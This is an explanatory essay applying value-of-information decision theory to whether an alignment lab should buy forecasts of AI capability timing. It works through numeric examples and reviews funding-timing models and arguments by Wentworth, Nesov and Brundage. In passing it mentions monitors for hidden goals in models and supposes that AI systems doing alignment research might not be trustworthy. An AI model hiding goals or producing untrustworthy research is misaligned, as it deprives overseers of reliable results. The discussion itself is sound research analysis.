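# When an alignment lab should pay for forecasts of AI capability timing

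## The lab's decision and how to calculate what a forecast is worth

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including systems far more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. The organisations that do this work (independent institutes, university groups and teams inside AI companies) have limited staff, money and computing power, so they have to choose among lines of research. Some research could produce useful results within a year or two, on models much like today's, while other research might need a decade. Where a lab should assign its staff depends partly on when dangerous capabilities arrive, and the lab has to commit before anyone knows the date.

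People in the field call their beliefs about that date "timelines". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the word for expert forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A capability-timing forecast is more exact, because it gives a probability distribution over the date by which AI systems reach a stated level of ability. The dates depend heavily on which level is stated. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the question within a single definition could shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda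 for the forecasting field, had already suggested that timelines lose much of their value because they predict abstract and poorly defined notions. A lab can avoid some of this problem by starting from its own decision and asking when AI systems will reach the level of ability at which it would want to be doing different work.

Around 1960, statisticians worked out how to put a price on information that someone might buy before making a choice. An alignment lab can use their method, with little change, to decide whether to pay for a forecast of AI capability timing. The method requires a list of options, a probability for each way the world might turn out, and a payoff for each option in each case.

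### What the lab commits and what it can buy

A research agenda is a line of alignment work with its own staff, compute (computing resources), methods and expected time to results. A lab has many to choose from. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of AI safety work, described 21 research areas in the guide to a request for proposals. They included activation monitoring, in which researchers read a model's internal states for signs of trouble, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Another area was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to settle on one solution when several would fit the data.

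Some of these agendas should produce results sooner than others. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes one of the faster ones. Its researchers use light tools to look inside current models instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely, which would take much longer. They expect to have working monitors for problems such as hidden goals fairly soon. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that timing matters because safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon. Presumably, the systems that matter would then resemble the ones researchers can already study.

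Once a lab has picked an agenda, some parts of the commitment are much easier to undo than others. The lab can redirect unspent money. It can usually use the same chips for a different experiment, although a long reservation of a particular kind of hardware is harder to get out of. Reassigning staff is harder still. Someone who joined to work on the mathematics of rational agents may have neither the wish nor the skills to build monitoring tools, and replacing them means recruiting again. A team also builds up code, data and a shared sense of which problems are tractable, and most of that loses its value when the team changes direction. A lab cannot recover lost time. If a group works on foundations for three years and dangerous capabilities arrive in the third, more money later won't make up for not having monitoring tools ready when they were needed.

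A forecast gets its value from these irreversible parts. A lab that could change agenda overnight at no cost would have no reason to pay anyone for a prediction; it could watch events and move when they moved. (Labs can also spend money on making a later switch cheaper, which gives them what economists call a real option and competes with forecasting for the same budget.)

The things a lab can buy to inform the choice differ more than the single word "forecast" suggests:

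- An expert panel or survey collects the judgement of AI researchers.
- Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other questions, and a lab can hire a group of them. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of a larger crowd.
- Compute-centric models project forward from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the amount of computation that goes into training. Simpler trend models extend a line through past results.
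- Capability measurement tests what systems can do now. One common measure is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, which evaluators such as METR track over time.
- The lab's own staff can do any of this, at the expense of the alignment work they would otherwise be doing.

Sarma and colleagues treat all such forecasts as one input among several. A lab leader and a research funder who accept the same distribution may still choose differently because they have different limits on how quickly they can act. Sarma and colleagues also think decision-makers have underused forecasts, in part because a probability alone doesn't show what a given course of action would change. The calculation below therefore starts from the courses of action.

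### Perfect and imperfect information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the standard definitions. A decision-maker must choose an act, *a*, without knowing the state of the world, θ, though she assigns a probability to each possible state. Each pairing of act and state has a utility, u(a, θ). With no further information, she picks the act with the highest expected utility. Had she known θ, she would have picked the act with the highest utility in that state. Knowing θ would have been worth the difference in utility between the two acts in that state, which is zero if she would have chosen the same act anyway.

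She does not know in advance which state she will learn about, so she averages the difference over all of them. The result is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

She learns the state before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second. Raiffa and Schlaifer also show that EVPI equals the expected regret (they say "opportunity loss") of the act she would pick today, and it is often faster to compute it that way.

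Real forecasts are imperfect. A panel delivers an answer, *z*, that is only sometimes right, and the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to revise her probabilities in the light of it before she chooses. The average gain from doing so is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = E_z[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) | z ] ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

She has to work this out before anyone has seen the panel's answer, so she needs to know how likely each answer would be in each state of the world. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modellers, explains that the calculation needs a statistical model of the data the proposed study would produce. Such a model is routine for a clinical trial, but for a forecast of AI capabilities the lab has to estimate how often similar forecasters are right about similar questions. This estimate is by far the most awkward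 input the lab has to supply.

Five years after Raiffa and Schlaifer, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard gave the idea a memorable form in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Anyone making a decision also needs to know how much the news would cost or earn them.

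Howard imagined a company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay to consult a clairvoyant. The company's costs could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs exactly would add 1/96 to that profit, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just under the rival or stay out.

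No study can beat a clairvoyant, so the most a lab should pay a clairvoyant, called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), is a ceiling on what any study of the same question is worth. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal machine against which engineers rate real ones, and thought the approach applied as well to setting up a research laboratory as to testing light bulbs. A lab can calculate EVPI first because it doesn't require an estimate of forecaster accuracy. If EVPI is below the price of the cheapest useful forecast, the lab can decide against buying one without further calculation.

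The payoffs can be in any unit, as long as the forecast's cost is in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest patients cured for a clinic, or hours spent on research. An alignment lab could use researcher-years, estimating how many it would give up to move from one outcome to another. These estimates will be rough, so the results will be too.

### An illustrative choice between two agendas

Suppose a lab can staff only one of two research agendas. Agenda S is short-term work on current models. Agenda L is a long programme that is useful only if there is time to finish it. The AI capability being forecast arrives "early" if it comes before a cut-off the lab has fixed, and "late" if it comes after. The lab puts the chance of early arrival at 0.4. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

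| | Early arrival (0.4) | Late arrival (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda S | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Agenda L | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |

With no forecast, the lab picks S, which has an expected payoff of 6.4 against 5.8 for L. It picks S even though it believes late arrival is more likely, because L would do so badly if arrival were early. The two expected payoffs are equal when the chance of early arrival is 5/14, or about 36 percent, and below that the lab would pick L. The lab's current belief is only about four percentage points above this threshold.

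A lab that knew when the capability would arrive would choose S in the early case and L in the late one, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. EVPI is therefore 9.4 − 6.4 = 3.0. The regret calculation gives the same figure. Choosing S has a regret of 0 if arrival is early and 5 if it is late, so its expected regret is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0.

If the lab instead consults a panel that is right 70 percent of the time in either case, the panel answers "late" with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. By Bayes' rule, that answer lowers the chance of early arrival from 40 percent to about 22 percent, well under the threshold for switching, so the lab switches to L. An answer of "early" raises the chance to about 61 percent, and the lab stays with S, as it would have done without paying. The panel's value therefore comes entirely from its "late" answers. The panel correctly answers "late"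 with probability 0.42, and the lab gains 5 by switching. It wrongly answers "late" with probability 0.12, and the lab loses 9 by switching to L when it needed S. The panel is worth 2.10 − 1.08 = 1.02, about a third of the clairvoyant's value.

Repeating this for other levels of accuracy gives the following values.

| How often the panel is right | EVSI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 54% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
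| 70% | 1.02 |
| 80% | 1.68 |
| 90% | 2.34 |
| 100% | 3.00 |

Below 6/11, about 54.5 percent, the panel is worth exactly zero. At 54 percent accuracy an answer of "late" lowers the chance of early arrival only to 36.2 percent, a shade above the 35.7 percent at which the lab would switch, so it picks S whatever it hears. The panel has told it something true and relevant, and the lab has no use for it. (A panel that was wrong 70 percent of the time would be as good as one that was right 70 percent of the time, if the lab knew it, since the lab could reverse the answers.)

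A dead zone like this can arise whenever someone chooses among a finite number of acts. Each act is best over a whole region of beliefs, so evidence that only moves a belief within its region doesn't change the decision. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the point to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that because free information can never hurt, if the first small amount is worth nothing, then the value must at some point rise faster than the quantity, unless the information is useless. In the example, the first four and a half points of accuracy above a coin-flip add nothing, and every further point adds 0.066. A lab that saves money by commissioning a forecast with half the improvement in accuracy may well get less than half the value.

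Whitmeyer also shows, however, that even a very small amount of information has some value if the decision-maker can choose its form. For example, a test that has a one in ten chance of settling the early-or-late question for certain, and otherwise reveals nothing, is worth a tenth of EVPI, or 0.3, while the 54 percent panel is worth zero. A lab with little to spend therefore has a reason to prefer evidence that might be decisive over evidence that will reliably shift its estimate by a few points.

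### The price, the wait and the purchase rule

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of an experiment from its EVSI to get its net gain. In their basic set-up, the only cost of information is what the decision-maker pays for it. *Sequential Decisions* states the limiting case as a basic theorem: when delay loses nothing, it is strictly better to put off a decision to observe evidence that might change it. Alignment labs can rarely wait without losing something. In the early-arrival case, the months spent waiting for a panel reduce the time left to do the work.

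Health economists meet the same problem with clinical trials. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, for instance, counts two costs of further research, the money spent on it and the delay in making and acting on a recommendation. Adding the second cost gives the purchase rule for a lab:

Buy the forecast only if EVSI > price + cost of delay.

Delay can change which of two sources of information is worth more. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical's toxicity. The quick test takes a year, costs $5,000 and leaves the answer uncertain across four orders of magnitude. The careful test takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows the range to two orders of magnitude. The paper values both for a regulator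 that steps in only when the evidence puts the risk clearly above a target, with a population of 350 million and a horizon of twenty years. If both results arrived immediately, the careful test would be worth more, at $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. With the delays included, the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion, and the difference in price hardly affects the result.

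A second kind of regulator weighs costs against benefits and is willing to act on what it already knows. For this regulator, the careful test was worse than no test, because people were still exposed during the five years of waiting. But the ranking changed when Hagiwara and colleagues assumed that the first regulator knew more about toxicity to begin with. The careful test was then worth more, even after its delay. These are simplified cases with assumed inputs, so only the method of accounting carries over to forecasting.

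The two-agenda lab can do the same calculation. Suppose a panel is right 90 percent of the time but takes two years to report, and that starting late halves what S delivers in the early case, from 10 to 5, while the other payoffs stay the same. The panel would be worth 2.34 if it reported today. There is a 0.36 probability that the capability arrives early and the panel correctly predicts it, and in that case the late start loses the lab 5. The delay therefore reduces the panel's value by 1.80, to 0.54. The 70 percent panel is worth nearly twice as much if it can report this month.

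The panel's price can be converted to the same units as its payoff. Suppose one unit of payoff is worth five researcher-years to this lab. The 70 percent panel is then worth about one unit, or five researcher-years, before costs. If running it takes two researcher-years (0.4 units) and a three-month wait cuts S's early payoff from 10 to 9 (an expected loss of 0.28 units), the lab comes out 0.34 units ahead, or a little under two researcher-years. The lab should buy the forecast, but a somewhat more expensive panel or a somewhat longer wait would eliminate the gain.

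The loss from delay depends on what the lab can do while it waits for the forecast. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* counts the benefit that patients get during a trial from the treatments doctors are already giving them. Similarly, a lab seldom sits idle until the forecast comes in, and if it can start on S in the meantime, it avoids most of the loss. It bears the full loss when waiting means holding up the hires or the compute contract on which everything else depends.

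### Three conditions for a forecast to be worth buying

The agendas' relative payoffs have to depend on the arrival date. In the example, L beats S by 5 if arrival is late, and EVPI is 0.6 times that gap. If S's payoff in the late case rises from 4 to 8, EVPI drops to 0.6. The 70 percent panel becomes worthless, because a correct switch now gains only 1 while a mistaken one still loses 9. The panel would have to be right about 86 percent of the time before the lab should act on it. A lab whose best agenda does fairly well whatever the arrival date (a robust agenda) can skip the remaining conditions and spend the money on research.

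The forecast also has to be accurate enough to change the lab's choice, and the accuracy required depends on what the lab already believes. With the original payoffs, a panel that is right 70 percent of the time has value only for labs that put the chance of early arrival between about 19 and 56 percent. A lab at 60 percent would stay with S even if the panel answered "late", so the panel is worth nothing to it, although its EVPI is still 2.0 and it would benefit from paying for a perfect forecast at a low enough price. Two labs with the same agendas and payoffs but different beliefs about timing can therefore both be right when one buys a forecast and the other turns it down. Whether anyone can forecast AI capabilities with 70 percent accuracy is an empirical question that this calculation doesn't address.

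Finally, the forecast has to arrive before the lab makes commitments that are hard to reverse. These tend to cluster around hiring rounds, compute contracts and grant renewals. If a panel reports a month after the lab has hired six theorists on three-year contracts, the lab may be unable to act on even an accurate forecast until those contracts end.

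## The case for paying: planning for the wrong date is expensive

Someone who expects powerful AI in five years has reason to spend money and staff time now, while someone who expects it in seventeen has reason to save, hire juniors and train them. Supporters of paying for forecasts think this difference is big enough to satisfy the first of the three conditions for most organisations working on AI risk. In their view, the right plan changes a lot with the date, and an organisation that follows the wrong plan loses a good part of what it could have achieved. The most direct attempt to measure that loss covers the pace of spending, which is simpler than the choice between research agendas.

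### Spending for an early date or a late one

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single philanthropic funder who controls all the money set aside to reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on gaining influence over AGI's development. The rest earns a return.

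Research and influence both accumulate, but with steeply diminishing returns. At Cook and Corlouer's best guesses, doubling a year's research spending makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence also decays, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. The two stocks together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness on the day it arrives. The funder looks for the schedule that maximises

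U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, 2 percent a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. U is therefore a probability of success that gives later successes somewhat less weight.

A funder who spends too slowly may still have most of the money unspent when AGI arrives, while one who spends too fast gets little for each extra dollar and gives up the return on savings. So the best pace depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If making AGI safe is moderately difficult, the optimal schedule spends an average of about 30 percent of capital a year for the rest of the 2020s when the median arrival date is 2030, 12 percent when it is 2040, and 10 percent when it is 2050. If the problem is hard, moving the median from 2030 to 2040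 cuts the rate from about 35 percent to about 8 percent.

A December 2022 extension of the model estimates the value of getting the date right. It uses two timeline models. Model A has a median of 2027, with half its probability between 2025 and 2030. Model B has a median of 2039, with half its probability between 2030 and 2060. The extension finds the best schedule for each, then tests both schedules under both timeline models.

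It does this once for the funder's money and once for what could be called capacity. In the capacity version, a team can either build capacity, for instance by hiring and training, or "crunch", which means using up capacity on work that reduces risk directly. An alignment lab is probably closer to this version, since its people are harder to replace than its money.

| Schedule followed | Utility if A is right | Utility if B is right |
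|---|---|---|
| Money, planned for A | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Money, planned for B | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Capacity, planned for A | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Capacity, planned for B | 0.113 | 0.217 |

A funder who has planned for B when A is right could raise utility by 20 percent by switching schedules. One who has planned for A when B is right could raise it by 35 percent. For capacity, the gains are about 19 and 47 percent. (The summary published with the extension has the direction reversed, with a 40 percent gain for moving from B to A and 20 percent for moving from A to B. The worked figures in the table are the ones to go by.)

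Wrongly planning for an early date is therefore the worse mistake, because it uses up capital or people that could have kept growing for another decade or more. The loss is greatest when AGI is hard to make safe and the planner was very confident that it would come soon. When AGI is easy to make safe, almost any schedule does fairly well.

Some of the utility in the table also doesn't depend on the schedule. At medium difficulty, the money model assumes a 10 percent chance of success even if AGI had arrived in the first year. As a share of what the funder's own spending adds, the losses from planning for the wrong date are therefore larger than the stated percentages.

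### From the cost of a mistake to the value of a forecast

To get from these losses to EVPI, the funder has to weight each one by its probability, as in the two-agenda example.

Suppose the funder thinks models A and B are equally likely to be right and can follow only one schedule. The schedule for A has an expected utility of (0.213 + 0.127) / 2 = 0.170, and the schedule for B has 0.175, so the funder picks B's. A funder who knew which model was right would average (0.213 + 0.172) / 2 = 0.1925. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 0.0175, a gain of 10 percent over B's schedule.

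That 10 percent gain is an upper limit, because a real funder can also follow a schedule between the two. A blended schedule might do better than 0.175 without any forecast, and the gain from perfect knowledge would then be smaller. It can't do better than 0.1925, since the schedules for A and B are already the best possible under their own models.

In the capacity version, EVPI at even odds is only about 6 percent, even though that version has the largest loss in the table. EVPI is low because the schedule for B is a fairly safe default. It loses 0.021 when A is right, while the schedule for A loses 0.069 when B is right.

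The model covers the whole field's money, so a 10 percent gain in utility is worth roughly $900 million on top of the $4 billion Cook and Corlouer assumed. They found that 10 percent more capital raises utility by about 5 percent and 50 percent more raises it by about 22 percent, so a 10 percent gain is equivalent to a little over a fifth more capital. This conversion is rough, because their figures for extra capital come from a run with a higher starting utility.

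An imperfect forecast is worth much less. If a panel picks the right model 70 percent of the time, it adds 0.0055 (about 3 percent) to the funder's utility in the money version, which is still worth more than $250 million by the same conversion. In the capacity version, the same panel is worth nothing to a team choosing between the two schedules, because an answer of "A" raises the team's credence in A only to 70 percent, and the schedule for A becomes the better choice at about 77 percent. A team that could adjust its schedule by degrees would get some value from the panel, though probably not much.

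The extension's results also show little or no gain from re-planning when credence in A shifts by less than ten points, and very little even when it moves from 40 to 60 percent. This is expected near the top of a smooth curve, where a slightly wrong schedule does almost as well as the best one. If the loss grows with the square of the error, a ten-point mistake causes about a hundredth of the loss that complete confidence in the wrong model would. For this purpose, a forecast that moves the median by a year is hardly worth having. The forecast worth paying for is one that might settle a large question, such as whether enlarging present systems will be enough to reach AGI or whether researchers still need difficult new ideas.

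In the extension, planners gain most when they were nearly certain of one model and then changed their minds. Even so, a confident planner may have little reason to buy a forecast. A funder who puts 90 percent on A expects to learn, most of the time, that the plan was right, so perfect information is worth only about 2 percent to that funder. An outsider who gives A and B even odds, and sees the same funder spending as if A were certain, would put the value at 13 percent. The case for paying is therefore strongest when someone is acting on a confident belief that might not survive much scrutiny, perhaps because it came from colleagues. A grant-maker could also have good reason to pay for a forecast that the lab it funds would decline to buy.

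Late warnings look even more valuable. Cook and Corlouer include an optional "fire alarm", from which the funder learns exactly how far off AGI is. A funder with six months' notice and a tenth of the remaining money to spend in that time has 36 percent higher utility than one with no alarm. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, the gain is 56 percent. These figures depend on the assumption that last-minute money can still buy useful research and influence, which is doubtful for work that needs new staff. But they suggest that a funder should value evidence that AGI is close, even when it comes too late for long-range planning.

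### Large projects and slow ones

Mistakes in pacing a budget are fairly easy to fix, since a funder can correct the rate every year. But some projects could absorb nearly all of a funder's money, and the decision to fund them depends directly on the probability that advanced AI arrives early. Backing a favoured frontier AI company or paying for chip production could take tens of billions of dollars, and political spending in the United States could take billions a year. Philanthropists could also pay to develop protective equipment, better pathogen detection and medical countermeasures, which compete with AI projects for the same money.

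If a project only pays off when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of early arrival doubles what a funder should be willing to pay for the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $1 billion and produces benefits worth $2.5 billion if AGI arrives within the decade, and nothing otherwise. The project is worth doing if the chance of early arrival is above 40 percent, so a funder who puts the chance at 30 percent turns it down. Perfect information about whether AGI will arrive in time would be worth $450 million to that funder, and a forecasting panel that is right 70 percent of the time would be worth $105 million. These values scale with the size of the project, so for a lab deciding on a $1 million compute contract with similar odds and payoffs, the panel is worth $105,000.

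One objection is that few real projects would be worthless if AGI came late. Money put into a careful AI company could still shape the industry's norms, public policy and public attitudes over a longer period. If backing such a company is a mistake, it is probably because doing so intensifies competition or speeds up development, which a forecast of dates wouldn't reveal. The objection partly holds for investments in companies, because a forecast is less valuable when the early and late payoffs are closer together. It applies less to something like reserving hardware that will be obsolete in four years.

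Slow projects have the opposite problem, because they are worth less the more likely AGI is to arrive before they produce their benefits. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* makes this argument about charities working on global health and animal welfare. It contrasts "fast" interventions, such as pain relief, with "slow" ones, such as schooling, whose benefits build up over many years. Its model multiplies each later year's benefit by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived. In one example, the best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. If the median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030 and everything else stays the same, spending shifts towards the fast intervention.

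The same discount applies to alignment research that takes years to finish, and it can be large. A ten-year agenda that began at the end of 2022 and is useful only if finished before AGI arrives has less than a one in four chance of finishing in time under timeline model A, and a better than even chance under model B. The agenda is therefore worth more than twice as much under B, a far bigger difference than any in the table of spending schedules. A funder who rejects a twenty-year programme because "AGI will come first" also needs to know roughly how likely that is. The programme keeps a tenth of its value if the chance of AGI within twenty years is 90 percent, and six-tenths if the chance is 40 percent.

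People can also apply this discount badly. *Enough about AI timelines*, which argues that the field talks about dates too much, describes people who abandon projects that might not reach their peak until 2029. They spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse, possibly even over the shorter period. They treat the median date as a deadline, ignoring the value a project produces before its peak and the chance that AGI arrives after the median. This is one observer's impression, with no count of how often it happens, but a full probability distribution would have served these people better than a single year.

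### How much weight the model can bear

Cook and Corlouer leave about 40 parameters for the user to set. Cook made the published estimates and reports thinking about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer. The ranges are correspondingly wide, with a 90 percent interval of $1 billion to $15 billion for money committed to AGI safety. One input soon went out of date. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, was estimated to have $32.3 billion available. That included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. In Cook and Corlouer's figures, halving the endowment reduces utility by 31 percent, about three times the most that perfect knowledge of the date could add at even odds.

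Other reasonable assumptions give different schedules. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the optimal spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even when AGI is expected very soon. If slow spending is best whether AGI comes early or late, a funder has less to gain from knowing which is right. In the capacity version, a reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that maximum crunching always began after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reductio of the model. Starting that late can make sense if a movement is growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling, but a lab that doesn't expect to grow so quickly shouldn't rely on the result.

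The assumption of a single funder is a bigger problem when applying the figures to one lab. The model largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer expect is its biggest weakness, particularly for late dates. A lab's best choice also depends on what everyone else is spending. Cook and Corlouer put the community's actual rate at 3 percent of capital a year at most, well below the optimum for either an early or a late date at medium difficulty. A small donor should therefore push for faster spending under both timeline models, so a forecast wouldn't change the decision. But a planner who becomes convinced that AGI is close would find more good opportunities still unfunded than the model assumes, which makes finding this out more valuable.

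The dates are four years old. In October 2022 the median on Metaculus was 2040, so model B was close to the crowd's view and model A was much shorter. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes how the average forecast there fell from about fifty years away to about five within five years. Some forecasts are still longer. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, though he said he couldn't rule it out within nine months. People still disagree about the date by enough to affect their plans, but medians of five and about twelve years are closer together than the five and seventeen in the extension, so planning for the wrong one would probably cost less now than the table implies. Anyone who wants current figures would have to rerun the model with new dates and a new starting budget.

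For an alignment lab, the model's main limitation is that it covers only the pace of spending and how to divide it between research and influence. It treats all research as one stock, so a year of work on monitoring tools counts the same as a year on the theory of rational agents, whenever AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that some strategies are particularly valuable only under specific assumptions about when AGI will arrive. The 10 percent ceiling on what a lab could gain from knowing the date is too low if research agendas are as sensitive to the date as the ten-year example suggests. It is too high if most useful alignment work is the same whatever the date, as sceptics of timelines research believe.

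## The case that dates rarely change a research agenda

Sceptics of timelines research can argue that even a perfect forecast would not change what a lab's researchers work on. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), a post of a few paragraphs that he defended at length in the comments.

### Eighteen months to deploy, five years to train

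At any given time, alignment researchers have a best current idea for making an AI system safe. Wentworth estimates that a team would need about 18 months to implement the idea, run basic tests and deploy it. He suspects the real figure is under six months, but allows for people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. He says complicated software projects generally take about 18 months. If a competent team needs longer, it has usually hit an unsolved research problem.

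If takeoff, the period of rapid growth in AI capabilities, is less than 18 months away, researchers should deploy the alignment idea they already have. If it is further off, they have time to look for a better one and should work on their basic understanding, whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred. This work doesn't have to be theoretical, since experiments and engineering may be the best way to learn.

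Hiring has a longer threshold. A lab can recruit a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study before making important progress, or an experienced person who can contribute now but probably won't improve much. The young recruit is a poor choice if AGI is three years away. If AGI is more than about five years away, Wentworth thinks labs should invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring, no matter how much longer it takes to arrive.

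In the two-agenda example, let "early" mean within 18 months, let S be deploying the best current idea, and let L be searching for a better one. Wentworth claims that L is better than S at every "late" date. He accepts that the difference between ten years and a hundred may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but a forecast that separates the two doesn't change the choice, so it is worth nothing to the lab. If L were also better in the early case, with a payoff of 11 instead of 1, it would be the best agenda at every date and EVPI would be zero.

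Wentworth makes a weaker claim, because he agrees that early arrival calls for different work. In 2022 he thought most forecasters were very confident that early arrival wouldn't happen. With a 2 percent chance of early arrival and the original payoffs, EVPI is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, compared with 3.0 at 40 percent.

A lab that follows this rule still has to notice when takeoff is 18 months away. One commenter doubted that anyone would start deploying just because a five-year forecast was now three and a half years old. A sensible team would check whether the developments behind the forecast had happened on schedule. So even on Wentworth's view, a lab has some reason to pay for short-range warning, but little to pay for a better estimate of a distant date.

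### Whether slow research pays before it is finished

Another commenter objected that some alignment ideas are only worth developing if there is enough time. Researchers might need many years to work out what makes something an agent, with few useful results before then. Better ways of confining an AI system might only gain a few weeks, but they could be ready soon. A lab choosing between these needs to know more than whether AGI is over 18 months away.

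Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from "convergent subproblems", bottlenecks that many approaches share. Solving one helps several approaches, so researchers get useful results along the way. His own work on abstraction grew out of the theory of agents, and he thought it might also help people who build tools for looking inside models. He doubts that research is on the right path if it doesn't address any shared bottleneck.

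Jacob Cannell, also in the comments, was less hopeful about late theoretical work. He thought most of the important theory behind AGI would be decades old by the time anyone built it, as the basic principles of aerodynamics were when the Wright brothers began their experiments. On this view, someone who expects AGI within ten years shouldn't start a research career that will produce nothing for the first five, and someone who expects it within five should move towards engineering.

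Vladimir Nesov gives a different reason to value unfinished research in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). Future AI systems could take over research that humans had no hope of completing in time. Even a very incomplete agenda would let people direct those systems towards a problem that people already partly understood, whereas without one they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematics of rational agents), and that it holds even if long timelines are very unlikely.

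The main objection is opportunity cost. A commenter accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. If only a few years remain, time spent on it is taken away from monitoring existing models or working on policy. The half-finished theory might also be wrong and could mislead the AI researchers. The commenter also suspected that the argument appealed to theorists partly because it justified what they were already doing.

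Other commenters doubted that the handover would happen. AI companies might keep their best models and most of their computing power for their own projects, so a theorist would need to convince company leaders that the agenda was worthwhile. Wentworth thought this was unlikely to matter, because several companies were competing closely and at least one would probably keep selling access to a model nearly as good as the best. People would also need a way to check the results, since the AI researchers might not be trustworthy.

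Wentworth and Nesov both argue, in effect, that L is worth more in the early case than the original example assumes. L is worth 9 when there is time to finish it. If short timelines cut that by a factor of ten, it is worth 0.9, close to the 1 in the original example, and the lab still picks S. But at a 40 percent chance of early arrival, the two agendas are equally good when L is worth 2.5 in the early case, a little over a quarter of its finished value, and above that the lab's default changes to L.

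Making the date irrelevant takes much more, because EVPI reaches zero only when L does as well as S in the early case. If L keeps half its value in that case and yields 4.5, the lab picks L, but a perfect forecast is still worth 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2, because S would yield 5.5 more than L if arrival were early. Nesov may well have shown that some people should keep working on agent foundations, but a lab could accept this and still have good reason to want a forecast.

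### What policy work needs from a forecast

Miles Brundage reached a similar conclusion to Wentworth's after about a decade in AI policy, including four years at OpenAI. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), he guessed that people had spent at least dozens of person-years on timelines, and possibly thousands. He thought much of the benefit had come from showing that AGI this century was reasonable to discuss. By 2022 people could cite expert surveys, detailed reports and a book by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Slightly more evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade anyone who had dismissed all this, and governments can act without a consensus.

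Brundage also thought that most of the necessary work was the same across any reasonable range of dates. AI companies needed better risk assessments and norms about what to publish, and governments needed competent staff and the beginnings of serious regulation. He thought these plans would change if the choice were between one year and a hundred, but not over the range of dates people argued about. Advance knowledge hadn't helped him much in practice either, even when he and his colleagues at OpenAI correctly expected rapid progress.

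He said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases in which people had sensibly changed their plans because of timelines research, when the evidence already available wouldn't have justified the change. A realistic example of two plausible dates leading to substantially different policies would also change his mind. He would also reconsider if timelines research turned out to be a useful step toward other valuable work.

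(A copy of the post on the forum LessWrong has a note at the top saying "I no longer stand by this post". The note probably comes from whoever posted the copy, because it also withdraws support for "Ajeya's report", which Brundage's text never mentions.)

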